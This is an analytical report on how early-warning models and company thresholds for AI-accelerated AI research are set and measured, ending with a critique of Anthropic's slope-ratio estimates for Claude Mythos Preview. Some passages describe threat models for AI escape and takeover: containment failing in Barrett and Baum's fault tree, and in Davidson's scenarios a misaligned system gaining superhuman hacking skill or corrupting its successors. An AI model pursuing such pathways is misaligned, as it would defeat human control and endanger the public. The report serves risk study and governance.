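# Quantifying poorly measured parameters in early-warning models of AI-driven catastrophic risk

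## Early-warning models and their uncertain parameters

An early-warning model of AI risk compares something people can measure today with the level at which they think serious danger begins. AI companies, regulators and outside researchers use such models to decide when an AI system needs stronger safeguards, or when work on it should pause. The dangers include cyberattacks on infrastructure, biological weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. People disagree about how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic. California's AI law SB-53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). The AI company Anthropic used a much higher threshold in its first safety policy: thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In *Measurement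 challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) objected that the policy gave no rigorous justification for such figures.

Flood forecasters can look up how high a river stood before earlier floods, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes. Modellers therefore have to estimate the danger threshold, and often the current level too, from little evidence. Some of these estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, so the decision to issue a warning can depend on a very uncertain number.

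### The parts of an early-warning model

The first part is an indicator, a quantity that someone can measure now and watch over time, such as an AI system's score on a test of hacking skill. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen indicators for tracking how far AI has taken over the work of AI research. They range from staff surveys to the share of research spending that goes on capital, and include capability tests as leading indicators.

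The indicator needs a threshold at which somebody acts, though the threshold need not be a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, quotes one developer's view that it is "not possible to define a fixed set of quantitative metrics" with current tests. That developer relies on expert deliberation. The review says the developer should still publish the tests and cut-offs it uses now, even if they are only conservative guesses, because outsiders need to be able to predict when safeguards will follow.

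An early-warning model has to link the indicator to the harm, and this link is usually its weakest part. Kasirzadeh treats a safety policy as a measurement model like those used in social science, where observable scores represent something unobservable, in this case the risk of catastrophe. Such a model can be reliable, in that different assessors reach the same answer, but it is valid only if that answer tracks the real risk. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, that people keep treating a capability score as the output of a risk model when it is an input. An AI model may be very good at hacking, but the damage also depends on who can use it and how well the targets defend themselves.

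Finally, the response to a warning takes time, because companies have to build safeguards and legislatures have to pass laws. A warning that comes on the day the danger begins is of little use, so much depends on the lead time, the gap between the warning and the danger. Chan and colleagues point out that human and institutional responses may not speed up when AI progress does. If a company sets its alarm one year short of the danger level at the current rate of progress, and progress then doubles in speed, the lead time falls to six months even though the legislature works no faster than before.

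### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold limits harm directly, by setting a level of likelihood and severity that somebody judges unacceptable. Older industries have many such thresholds. US aviation rules allow no more than one failure that would prevent safe flight and landing per billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A capability threshold limits what an AI system can do before extra safeguards become necessary. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, because testing a model's abilities is far easier than estimating the deaths it might cause.

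*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes three steps for deriving a capability threshold from a limit on risk. The first is to decide how much risk is too much. The second is to build a risk model, which maps the pathways by which AI capabilities could lead to harm. The third is to find the capability at which the modelled risk would exceed the limit.

The arithmetic is simple in outline. Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm along each pathway as

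expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

and then add up the pathways and subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. Take an invented case with no such background harm. Criminals make about 320 attempts a year at some kind of attack, and each success costs about $3.2 million, so the yearly loss would be roughly $1 billion if every attempt succeeded. A regulator will tolerate $100 million. The capability threshold is then whatever level of AI ability lets one attempt in ten succeed.

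Now suppose the regulator knows only that there are between 100 and 1,000 attempts a year, and that each success costs between $1 million and $10 million. Using the high figures, annual losses reach the regulator's limit when one attempt in a hundred succeeds, but using the low figures, they reach it only if every attempt succeeds. The same tolerance for losses could therefore put the capability threshold anywhere from a 1% to a 100% success rate.

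Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, mainly because risk estimates are unreliable. There are few past incidents to draw on. Companies know what their models can do, but governments know more about would-be attackers. Fixing a limit in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. The compromise seems sensible, although a threshold only loosely constrains a company that may override it whenever the estimates look doubtful.

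In practice, the derivation is still rare. Anterola and colleagues judged in 2026 that companies had set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification. They tried the method on cyber and biological risk, but found the biological evidence too weak to support any number. For AI that automates AI research, they did not model harm and instead proposed monitoring the rate of AI progress.

### Three meanings of "acceleration"

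The concern behind that proposal is that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more. In discussions of this feedback, "acceleration", "uplift" and "speed-up" refer to at least three different quantities.

- Task speed-up is how many times faster a given piece of work goes with AI than without it.
- Researcher uplift is how many times more research output a person produces with AI.
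- The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI capabilities as a whole advance because AI helps to build AI.

Task speed-up can be much larger than researcher uplift. Suppose a researcher spends four hours coding with an AI agent, at four times the normal speed, and four hours in meetings, at the normal speed. The coding yields sixteen hours' worth of work and the meetings four, so the researcher does twenty hours' worth in eight. The task speed-up is 4, but the researcher uplift is 2.5. This example comes from a study by METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, of 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its own staff. Task speed-ups in the sessions ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR treats these as a soft upper limit on uplift, partly because people use agents for things they would never have bothered to do by hand. Even the 2.5 is generous for the same reason, since it values the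 extra code as highly as code the researcher would have written anyway.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a two-step rule of thumb for converting researchers' uplift into a multiplier on AI progress. (Mythos is an Anthropic model.) The first step is to estimate the speed of AI research. Research needs computing power for experiments as well as people, so its speed is roughly proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If everyone at a company has an uplift of 2.5 and computing power stays the same, research runs 2.5^0.55, or about 1.65, times faster. The second step is to apply that speedup only to the share of AI progress that comes from better algorithms, which is around two thirds. The rest comes from bigger training runs, which faster researchers do not speed up. The progress multiplier is therefore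 2/3 × 1.65 + 1/3, or about 1.4.

The figures 4, 2.5 and 1.4 all describe the same day. Anthropic watches for a doubling of the pace of progress, and anyone who compared the 4 with that threshold would conclude that it had been passed. When Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain among its staff, Redwood Research complained that outsiders could not tell which quantity the company meant.

### Where the numbers come from

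Parameter values in these models come from four kinds of source, one of which is a measured trend. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems choose experiments compared with human experts, and expresses their skill as a multiple of computing power. That multiple has recently doubled with every 4.6-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The 95% range for the 4.6 figure is 3.1 to 8.8. The difference compounds, so over ten index points the multiple grows about ninefold if it doubles every 3.1 points, but little more than twofold if it doubles every 8.8.

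Surveys are another source. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they create with AI. It preferred this question to one about speed because AI changes which tasks people take on, but the answers are still self-reports.

Researchers use economic models to estimate quantities that nobody has observed. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, used one to infer researcher uplift at Anthropic from the amount of code its staff produce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models when AI progress would keep speeding up without growth in staff or computing power. This happens in the model when a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the flow of new improvements by more than 1%, once all the feedback loops are added together. In ECI terms, each extra point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.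 The paper estimates the actual figure at around 9%, based on engineers' reported uplift.

The authors describe the uncertainty in both the data and the model as vast, so the margin may be less comfortable than it looks. They list what AI companies would have to disclose to reduce this uncertainty, beginning with how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside their laboratories. Their model also leaves out AI's growing skill at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* includes it and finds that progress is self-sustaining whenever another parameter, the return to researcher quality, exceeds about 0.21, so the conclusion also depends on an estimate of that parameter.

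The last source is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical judgements from people who know the subject. METR (2025) helped run a pilot study on whether the pace of AI progress might triple. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the median probability as 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among skilled generalist forecasters.

### Ranges, sensitivity and simulation

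Risk analysts distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. If attackers make 320 attempts a year and each has a known 3% chance of success, chance alone will produce between about 5 and 15 successes in most years. If the success rate could be anything from 1% to 10%, the expected number of successes ranges from about 3 to 32. *Information Fusion of Conflicting Input Data* notes that more information reduces only epistemic uncertainty, which is the dominant kind in AI risk. A review of natural hazards, cited in *Navigating and attributing uncertainty in future tropical cyclone risk estimates*, found that analysts often treat epistemic uncertainty as if it were aleatory and so can understate how uncertain they are.

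Modellers express uncertainty about a parameter as a range, such as a low and a high value meant to contain the truth with 90% probability. Someone whose 90% ranges contain the truth nine times in ten is well calibrated. Touzet and colleagues recommend training experts in calibration before asking them for estimates. The training can use questions with known answers, but it may never be possible to score an expert's estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is.

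Sensitivity analysis means changing an input within its plausible range and seeing whether the conclusion changes. Redwood Research prefers an exponent on labour of 0.55 but considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. For a researcher uplift of 4, the preferred value gives a progress multiplier of about 1.75, while 0.3 gives 1.3 and 0.7 gives 2.1. Whether the multiplier reaches a doubling threshold therefore depends on an exponent that nobody has measured well. By contrast, Kwa's estimate changes by no more than 3% when the assumed ease of substituting coding for other research work varies fourfold. However, Kwa held the share of time spent on coding fixed at one half, so the estimate's sensitivity to that share is untested.

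Modellers use Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how uncertainty in all the parameters together affects a model's result, which changing one input at a time does not show. A computer draws a value for each parameter from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of the results measures the uncertainty of the answer.

Suppose each of the three factors in the invented attack example has a 90% range with a tenfold spread: 100 to 1,000 attempts, a success rate of 1% to 10%, and $1 million to $10 million per success. If the factors are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median loss is $32 million a year, with a 90% range from about $4 million to $230 million. The combined spread is more than fiftyfold, although the spread of each input looked tolerable. Multiplying all the low values and then all the high ones gives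 a much wider range, $1 million to $1 billion, because three independent factors are seldom all at the same extreme.

The average loss is $66 million, twice the median, because a few very bad outcomes raise it. A limit on expected harm applies to the average, so reporting the median understates the risk. Both figures are below the regulator's $100 million limit, but about one run in six exceeds it. Learning one of the three factors exactly would halve the spread, to 26-fold.

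The result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. If attackers try more often when their tools work better and the targets are richer, the factors rise together, and in the extreme case the estimate again spans the full thousandfold range. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependence. Running a simulation more times also does not correct poor inputs.

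### Levels of uncertainty treatment

A decision may not need all of this analysis. Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, distinguished six levels at which a risk analysis can treat uncertainty, and Touzet and colleagues apply them to AI. The table illustrates each level with the invented example. In the last two rows, attempts and damage are assumed to vary by chance from year to year, while the success rate is fixed but unknown.

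| Level | What the analyst provides | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard | AI could help these attackers |
| 1 | The worst case | $10 billion: 1,000 attempts, all successful, at $10 million each |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | $1 billion: all three factors at the top of their ranges |
| 3 | A single best estimate | $32 million |
| 4 | One curve showing the probability of each level of loss | A 17% chance of losing more than $100 million |
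| 5 | A family of such curves, which shows how far the analyst's knowledge or the experts' opinions diverge | A 1% chance of that loss if the success rate is 1%, and a 50% chance if it is 10% |

The step from level 4 to level 5 matters most here. The 17% combines two different situations, one in which the regulator can relax and one in which the limit is as likely as not to fail this year. Earthquake engineers draw families of curves for the same purpose. According to *Earthquake hazard and risk analysis for natural and induced seismicity*, separating chance from ignorance makes no difference to someone who needs only the average hazard, but it matters to someone who needs to know how far off the estimate could be. Touzet and colleagues want people making high-stakes decisions about AI to aim for the upper levels.

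*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016), an early model in the field, uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the conditions that must combine to cause it. The tree's third layer has six conditions that must all hold, including that containment fails and that human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail. Each condition is either true or false. Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because many of the parameters were "highly uncertain" and rigorous estimates would have required much more research. They thought the diagram could still show which precursor events to monitor.

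## How AI companies set thresholds for faster AI progress

Barrett and Baum could leave their probabilities blank, but a company that wants a working warning system has to choose a threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each chosen one for AI that speeds up AI research. All three track how fast AI is improving, and none derives its threshold from a level of harm. Anterola and colleagues doubt that anyone could do so yet, because AI-accelerated research has no precedent from which to model the harm. The general worry is that faster progress shortens the lead time for defenders and may produce systems that their developers understand less well.

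### The three thresholds

Google DeepMind's threshold is the least specific. In the September 2025 version of its safety framework, which Anterola and colleagues quote, a model meets the threshold if its use in AI development has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". The wording gives no multiple or duration for the acceleration and no dates for the historical rates.

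OpenAI's April 2025 version is much more specific. A model crosses the threshold if it causes a "generational" improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is a new generation in four weeks, which implies that the same step took about twenty weeks in 2024.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the company's current wording. It took effect in July and was still the latest version when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2. A model can cross this threshold by being able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The threshold can also be met by a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires that Anthropic observe or expect capabilities to improve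 at double the baseline rate, and that automated research plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Acceleration from extra staff or computing power does not count. Because an expectation is enough, Anthropic was able to announce in November 2026 that it had met the threshold based on future models, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

### What a doubling means

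Anthropic explains the doubling in terms of effective compute, the computing power that older training methods would have needed to match a new model. Suppose developers triple their computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, so that effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year, because one year would bring two years of normal progress (9 × 9). Doubling the yearly gain to 18-fold would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast as normal.

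The same example shows how much AI would have to contribute. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one. Doubling the overall rate of progress therefore requires tripling the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress, as Redwood Research estimates, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast.

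### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set the relevant threshold at the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) changed it to the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noted that the new phrase could refer to either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic reworded it to specify the pace. Under Redwood Research's conversion, a researcher uplift of 2 gives a progress multiplier of only about 1.3.

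Anthropic described the April change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the substance. That seems to understate the change, because the company also switched the baseline from the 2018–2024 rate to the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. People can only estimate how fast AI would be improving today without AI's help, whereas someone with the right data can measure a historical rate.

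In July Anthropic added a second comparison. Progress must now also be double the fastest rate the company has seen over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions. Suppose a company's best such stretch was 15 points a year on a capability index. Growth in computing power then slows, so progress without AI would fall to 8 points a year, but AI research tools raise it to 16. That counts as doubling under the April wording, but under the July wording progress would have to reach 30.

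Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of a dramatic feedback loop, known as recursive self-improvement. The company reasons that if AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, the existing trend may continue. The argument is fair, but a company in that position would already depend heavily on AI for its research, and progress could jump if the slowdown ended. The revision can only make the threshold harder to meet, since the April comparison still applies. Anthropic nevertheless declared the threshold met four months later, and admitted in the same changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

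The consequences of crossing the threshold have also changed. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress required at least enough security to stop states from stealing it. Since February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow unilaterally. It commits to an outside review if it publishes a heavily redacted risk report on a model past the threshold. It also commits to delaying development in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead over every competitor and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

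### Davidson's argument for a threefold threshold

Anthropic has explained what it wants its threshold to detect, but it has not published a calculation for the number two. Anterola and colleagues complain of limited justification from OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well. Davidson (2025) gives a much fuller argument for a particular number in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, a rough research note for Forethought, an organisation outside these companies. The note derives a threshold from a threat model, then uses that threshold to set warning signs and protections.

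Davidson worries most about software progress, meaning better algorithms, data and tools, because it can continue without more chips. The need for computing power currently restrains the race between AI companies, which have to wait for new chips or the money to buy them. Companies also know roughly how much computing power their rivals own, so they can rule out extremely rapid secret progress by a rival. Fast software progress would remove both restraints. A careless company, a thief with a stolen model or an AI system with harmful goals might then reach superhuman skill at hacking, persuasion or strategy before anyone could manage the risks. Even a company that kept its AI safe could gain illegitimate power by controlling an AI workforce that produces more than millions of top human experts.

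Davidson sets the danger threshold at AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. A company that used to halve the computing power needed to train a given model each year would instead cut it to an eighth each year. He compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year without any extra training compute, except that the starting point would already be an extremely capable system. He expects that tripling the pace would require AI that can automate more than 75% of AI research tasks, and that progress might speed up further soon afterwards.

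The 75% figure fits Redwood Research's conversion reasonably well. With a fixed supply of computing power for experiments, tripling the speed of research requires a researcher uplift of about 7.4. AI would have to do 86% of the work to achieve that, even if automated tasks took no time. These figures are not estimates of harm, however. Davidson gives good reasons to worry about a threefold pace, but they would support a threshold of 2.5 or 4 nearly as well.

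He proposes that companies act before they reach three. One warning sign is three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020–23 pace, within 18 months, if AI is plausibly the cause. The long window makes a lucky streak less likely to count as a warning. If AI is very probably the cause, one year's worth of progress in six months is enough. He says companies should measure their progress every two months and use staff surveys and randomised trials to judge how much AI contributes. If they see either warning sign, they should pause at least temporarily while they investigate the cause.

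The lead time this gives depends on how quickly progress is accelerating. If the pace of software progress doubles every three years, it will be about 2.4 times the baseline when the 18-month total reaches three years' worth and the alarm is triggered. The company then has about a year before the pace reaches the danger threshold of three times the baseline. If the pace doubles every year, it will already be past that threshold, at 3.2 times the baseline, when the alarm is triggered. In that case, the six-month version would be triggered about four months before the pace reaches the threshold.

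Davidson recognises that this warning sign would fail if progress accelerated suddenly, so he adds a test of what AI can do on its own. A company might choose ten AI research tasks and argue that a system unable to do five of them could not speed up progress much. It must be very implausible that an AI could fail the test and still triple the pace of software progress, but the test need not measure the acceleration accurately. If a model passes and the company doubts the result, it can pause, give the model to a few employees, and measure how much it helps them. If the company then decides to continue, it should revisit the decision every month for six months and design a new test that would make it pause if a model passed.

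A company that sees either sign should stop development unless it has strong protections in place. Davidson puts three of them ahead of the rest:

- The company's security must withstand both a well-resourced state and the company's own best AI systems.
- Alignment, containment and internal monitoring must together prevent a misaligned system from corrupting the development of its successors.
- A responsible outside body must approve high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities rapidly.

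He gives somewhat lower priority to an explicit speed limit on AI development, a governance structure that lets the company put the public interest ahead of its shareholders' interests, and better forecasts of progress. He is least sure about a rule that companies use, for example, more than twice as much computing power running AI on alignment research as on improving capabilities.

By this standard, Anthropic's warning comes late. In its own ninefold example, a doubling of overall progress corresponds to a tripling of software progress, the point at which Davidson thinks extreme danger may begin. His warning sign, a doubling of software progress, would make overall progress only 1.5 times as fast. The comparison is rough because the baselines differ, but it gives some reason to treat a doubling of overall progress as serious.

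### Comparing twofold and fivefold progress

Anterola and colleagues wanted a minimum threshold that all three companies had in effect already accepted. To compare Anthropic's factor of two with OpenAI's factor of five, they asked how far each would put AI ahead of the baseline trend. Suppose capability normally rises by r points a year. At k times that rate for T years it rises by k × r × T, where the baseline would have given r × T, so

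extra progress = (k − 1) × r × T

If r is the usual annual rate of progress, doubling it for one year gives (2 − 1) × r × 1, or one year's worth of extra progress. Progress at five times the usual rate for m months gives (5 − 1) × r × m/12, or m/3 years' worth. The two are equal when m is 3. The same holds for exponential growth if the extra progress is expressed as a ratio. In Anthropic's ninefold example, either threshold leaves effective compute at nine times the trend level.

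The proof is correct, but it depends on reading OpenAI's "several months" as three, which is rather short. If "several" means six, OpenAI's threshold requires two years of extra progress, which would put effective compute 81 times above trend. Progress would have to run at double the trend rate for two years to reach that threshold.

It also depends on the authors' assumption that the 2024 rate, which OpenAI uses, equals the average for 2018–2024. If progress in 2024 was 1.5 times as fast as that average, five times the 2024 rate would be 7.5 times the average, and three months at that rate would give about 1.6 years of extra progress on the older scale instead of one. Anthropic had in any case dropped the 2018–2024 baseline three months before the paper appeared.

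The same amount of extra progress may be more dangerous if it happens faster. AI gets a year ahead of trend in twelve months under Anthropic's threshold and in three months under OpenAI's. Under OpenAI's threshold, governments and defenders would therefore have a quarter of the time to react, and AI would be improving two and a half times as fast at the end of the period as under Anthropic's.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common floor of at least five times the trend rate for at least three months, measured on the ECI. They chose the fivefold version because it takes more advanced AI to trigger, so a company that accepts an earlier alarm should not object to it. This makes sense as a minimum, but it would miss some large accelerations. Progress at a steady four times the trend would never cross the floor, even though after one year it would put AI three years ahead of the trend, three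 times the extra progress that Anthropic's doubling implies.

### The choice of baseline

| Threshold | Multiple | Baseline | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 2 | 2018–2024 | One year |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 2 | Expected rate without significant AI help | One year |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 2 | The April baseline and the fastest extended past rate without such help | One year |
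| OpenAI, April 2025 | 5 | 2024 | "Several months" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | None given | "Historical rates" | None given |
| Davidson, danger | 3, software only | 2020–23 | None given |
| Davidson, warning | 2, software only | 2020–23 | 18 months, or 6 if AI is very probably the cause |
| Anterola and colleagues | 5 | 2018–2024 or 2024 | At least 3 months |

A long baseline period gives a more precise estimate of the trend, but if progress was already accelerating, it also gives a slower trend, which makes current progress look faster by comparison. Anterola and colleagues say the baseline period must stay fixed, whichever period is chosen. If the speed of progress doubled every year and the company always compared it with the year before, the ratio would stay at 2, even after five years, when progress would be 32 times faster than at the start.

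The choice of baseline can determine whether a threshold appears to have been crossed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate's range is 1.3 to 3, so progress may or may not have doubled. If progress in that baseline period was itself 1.5 times as fast as the 2018–2024 average, to take a hypothetical figure, the same estimate measured against the older average would be 3, with a range of about 2 to 4.5, and a doubling would look nearly certain. A recent baseline may also hide some of the acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect, because developers were already using AI in their research by 2025.

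### For and against simple thresholds

The best argument for a round number is that people can agree on it and check it. Anterola and colleagues point out that if nobody can compare or audit thresholds, a careless company can claim to be as safe as its rivals, and the rivals come under pressure to relax their own standards. Outsiders can plot public ECI scores and see whether the slope has reached five times the trend without settling whether AI caused the acceleration. The authors think that faster progress may justify extra safeguards whatever its cause.

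Checking whether a company has crossed its threshold is hard in practice. A company can delay a release to keep its measured rate down, so an auditor may need to see unreleased models. METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. People who have seen the same data can also disagree about whether progress has doubled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold in July.

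The main objection is that the rate of progress does not measure the level of danger. Doubling the rate matters much less when AI systems are weak than when they are close to being able to design weapons, and slow progress can reach the same capabilities without setting off any alarm. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) offers two thresholds that are not multiples of the rate of progress. One is the point at which a company would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. The other, which is much closer to harm, is the point at which AI agents, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power of a leading training run, could within about a year gain the ability to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions.

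These definitions are tied more closely to the reasons for concern, but the second would be very hard to test before it was too late. Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as communication tools and do not intend them to trigger action. They also estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. If the rate of progress doubles, AI will advance in that time by at least as much as it would in four years at the ordinary rate, so a company that starts preparing only when it detects the doubling will probably be too late.

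## Claude Mythos Preview and the measured rise in the rate of progress

Anthropic first tried to measure a doubling in the rate of progress in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners because the model was skilled at hacking. The model's *System Card* (2026) introduced the slope ratio, which compares the recent rate of improvement with an earlier rate. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on how Anthropic calculated it. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model.

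The company used to rely on a set of research tasks that an AI system would probably have to master before it could speed up AI research much, so a model that failed them was safely below the threshold. Mythos Preview passed nearly all of them, as its immediate predecessors had, so the company needed a new indicator.

Anthropic uses the overall rate of progress mainly to rule out danger. If capabilities are not improving faster than before, AI is presumably not speeding them up. If they are improving faster, the company has to find out why. However, a steady rate doesn't rule out an AI speedup if AI is offsetting a slowdown elsewhere.

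### From many benchmarks to one score

The slope ratio uses the Anthropic ECI (AECI), the company's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Both indexes rest on item response theory, a technique from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Ho and colleagues adapted it to AI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The theory assumes that

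expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50% on it. The steepness determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results at once. Models don't all have to take the same benchmarks, as long as enough of the tests overlap to place every model on the same scale.

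The scale has no natural zero or unit. Anthropic anchors it by giving Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from June 2024, a score of 130. A ratio of slopes stays the same whatever the zero and the unit, but it does depend on the assumption that a point gained near 160 represents as much progress as a point gained near 130.

In April, Anthropic had data on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public collection, and on hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Few models and benchmarks link the two sets, so AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch's.

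A bigger problem was that most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 155 and a steepness of 0.2. A model with a capability of 155 should score 50% on it, and a model at 160 should score 73%, which is a clear difference. On an equally steep benchmark with a difficulty of 130, the same two models should score 99.3% and 99.8%, and a few faulty questions could hide the difference. At any time, few benchmarks are hard enough to measure the best model well, but that model's capability score matters most for detecting acceleration.

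To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic repeated the whole fit 100 times, each time using a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reported the range that contained the middle 95% of the results. This range shows how much a score depends on which of the company's benchmarks are used. It probably understates the total uncertainty, because any two samples share most of their benchmarks. If the score were a simple average, results from these samples would vary only half as much as results from entirely new sets of benchmarks the size of the full collection.

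The refits also don't account for what Anthropic calls its greatest uncertainty, the choice of which benchmarks to include. A different but equally reasonable collection could give more or less weight to the things Mythos Preview is good at. Anthropic used the benchmarks it regularly tracks, and admits that this is a selection too.

### Two lines and their ratio

To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots its models' scores against time. It keeps only models that set a new record for the company, each at its best-scoring settings. It then picks one model as a breakpoint and fits one straight line to the points up to the break and another to the points after it. The slope ratio is the second slope divided by the first.

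Anthropic did this three times, placing the break at each of the three record-setting models before Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the slope rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, which gives the ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6 (February 2026), it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, which gives 4.3.

Moving the break by ten weeks more than doubles the estimated ratio of the new rate of progress to the old, because one high score makes a short line very steep. Suppose a hypothetical company's progress never speeds up, but its latest model scores 5.8 points above a steady trend of 13.6 points a year. If the second line leaves the trend 61 days before that model, it has to climb about 8 points in two months, and progress appears to be 3.6 times as fast as before. The ratio falls to 2.2 if the line leaves the trend 134 days before the model, and to 1.4 if it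 leaves a year before. Real fits are messier because the earlier scores do not lie exactly on a line. Still, a single jump can produce almost any ratio, depending on where the break is placed, and the ratio does not show whether the trend has become steeper or has only moved up.

The range of 1.86 to 4.3 comes from analysing almost the same data with three different breakpoints. It is not a 95% confidence interval, which would come from a procedure that captures the true value 95% of the time. All three ratios depend on the same last point, Mythos Preview, so if its score is too high, all three are too high. A fourth breakpoint might have widened the range without adding any evidence. To get a proper confidence interval, Anthropic would have to choose a rule for placing the break, recalculate the ratio in each of its refits, and allow for the choice of benchmarks. The result would probably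 be wider than the published range.

Even the published range includes the threshold. At the low end, the rate of progress slightly less than doubles, and at the high end it more than quadruples. The threshold also refers to two years of progress in one year, but the second line covers only two months if the break is placed at the latest point, and about four and a half months if it is placed at Opus 4.5.

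Anthropic made two further checks. It removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the ratio changed. It also repeated the fit for each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. If so, the jump in April would be much less interesting. The company gives no figures for either check, and its descriptions are hard to reconcile. It says in one place that the tests confirmed the "relative stability" of the ratio, but says in its conclusion that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with the data and method.

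The jump is probably real. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend, and when it re-scored the model in June, the bottom of the 95% range was only 2.7 points below the estimate. Even if that distance is doubled to allow for the overlap between samples, the model is still slightly above the trend. How fast progress had become by April is much less certain.

### Did AI cause the rise?

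A doubling in the rate of progress counts under Anthropic's policy only if automated research plausibly explains much of it. Anthropic gave several reasons for thinking that automated research did not explain much of the measured rise. For example, it calculated that a fourfold productivity gain reported by staff would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two. Two of its other reasons concern the slope itself.

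The first is that people made the advances behind the jump. Anthropic interviewed the researchers who made them, and they confirmed that they had worked without significant help from the AI models of the time. The company calls this its most direct evidence, and also the hardest for it to substantiate in public because the advances are commercially sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more detail.

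If the researchers are right, this is a strong reason. But they had to judge how the work would have gone without AI, which nobody observed. Suppose a team needs six months to turn an idea into a working method, and AI agents that write code and run experiments cut this to four. The team could truthfully credit a human with the idea, even though AI made the work go 1.5 times as fast. Small savings like this across hundreds of projects would be easy to overlook in interviews about a few big advances. Anthropic's claim also covers only the gains it could identify, and Anthropic does not say how much of the jump those gains explain.

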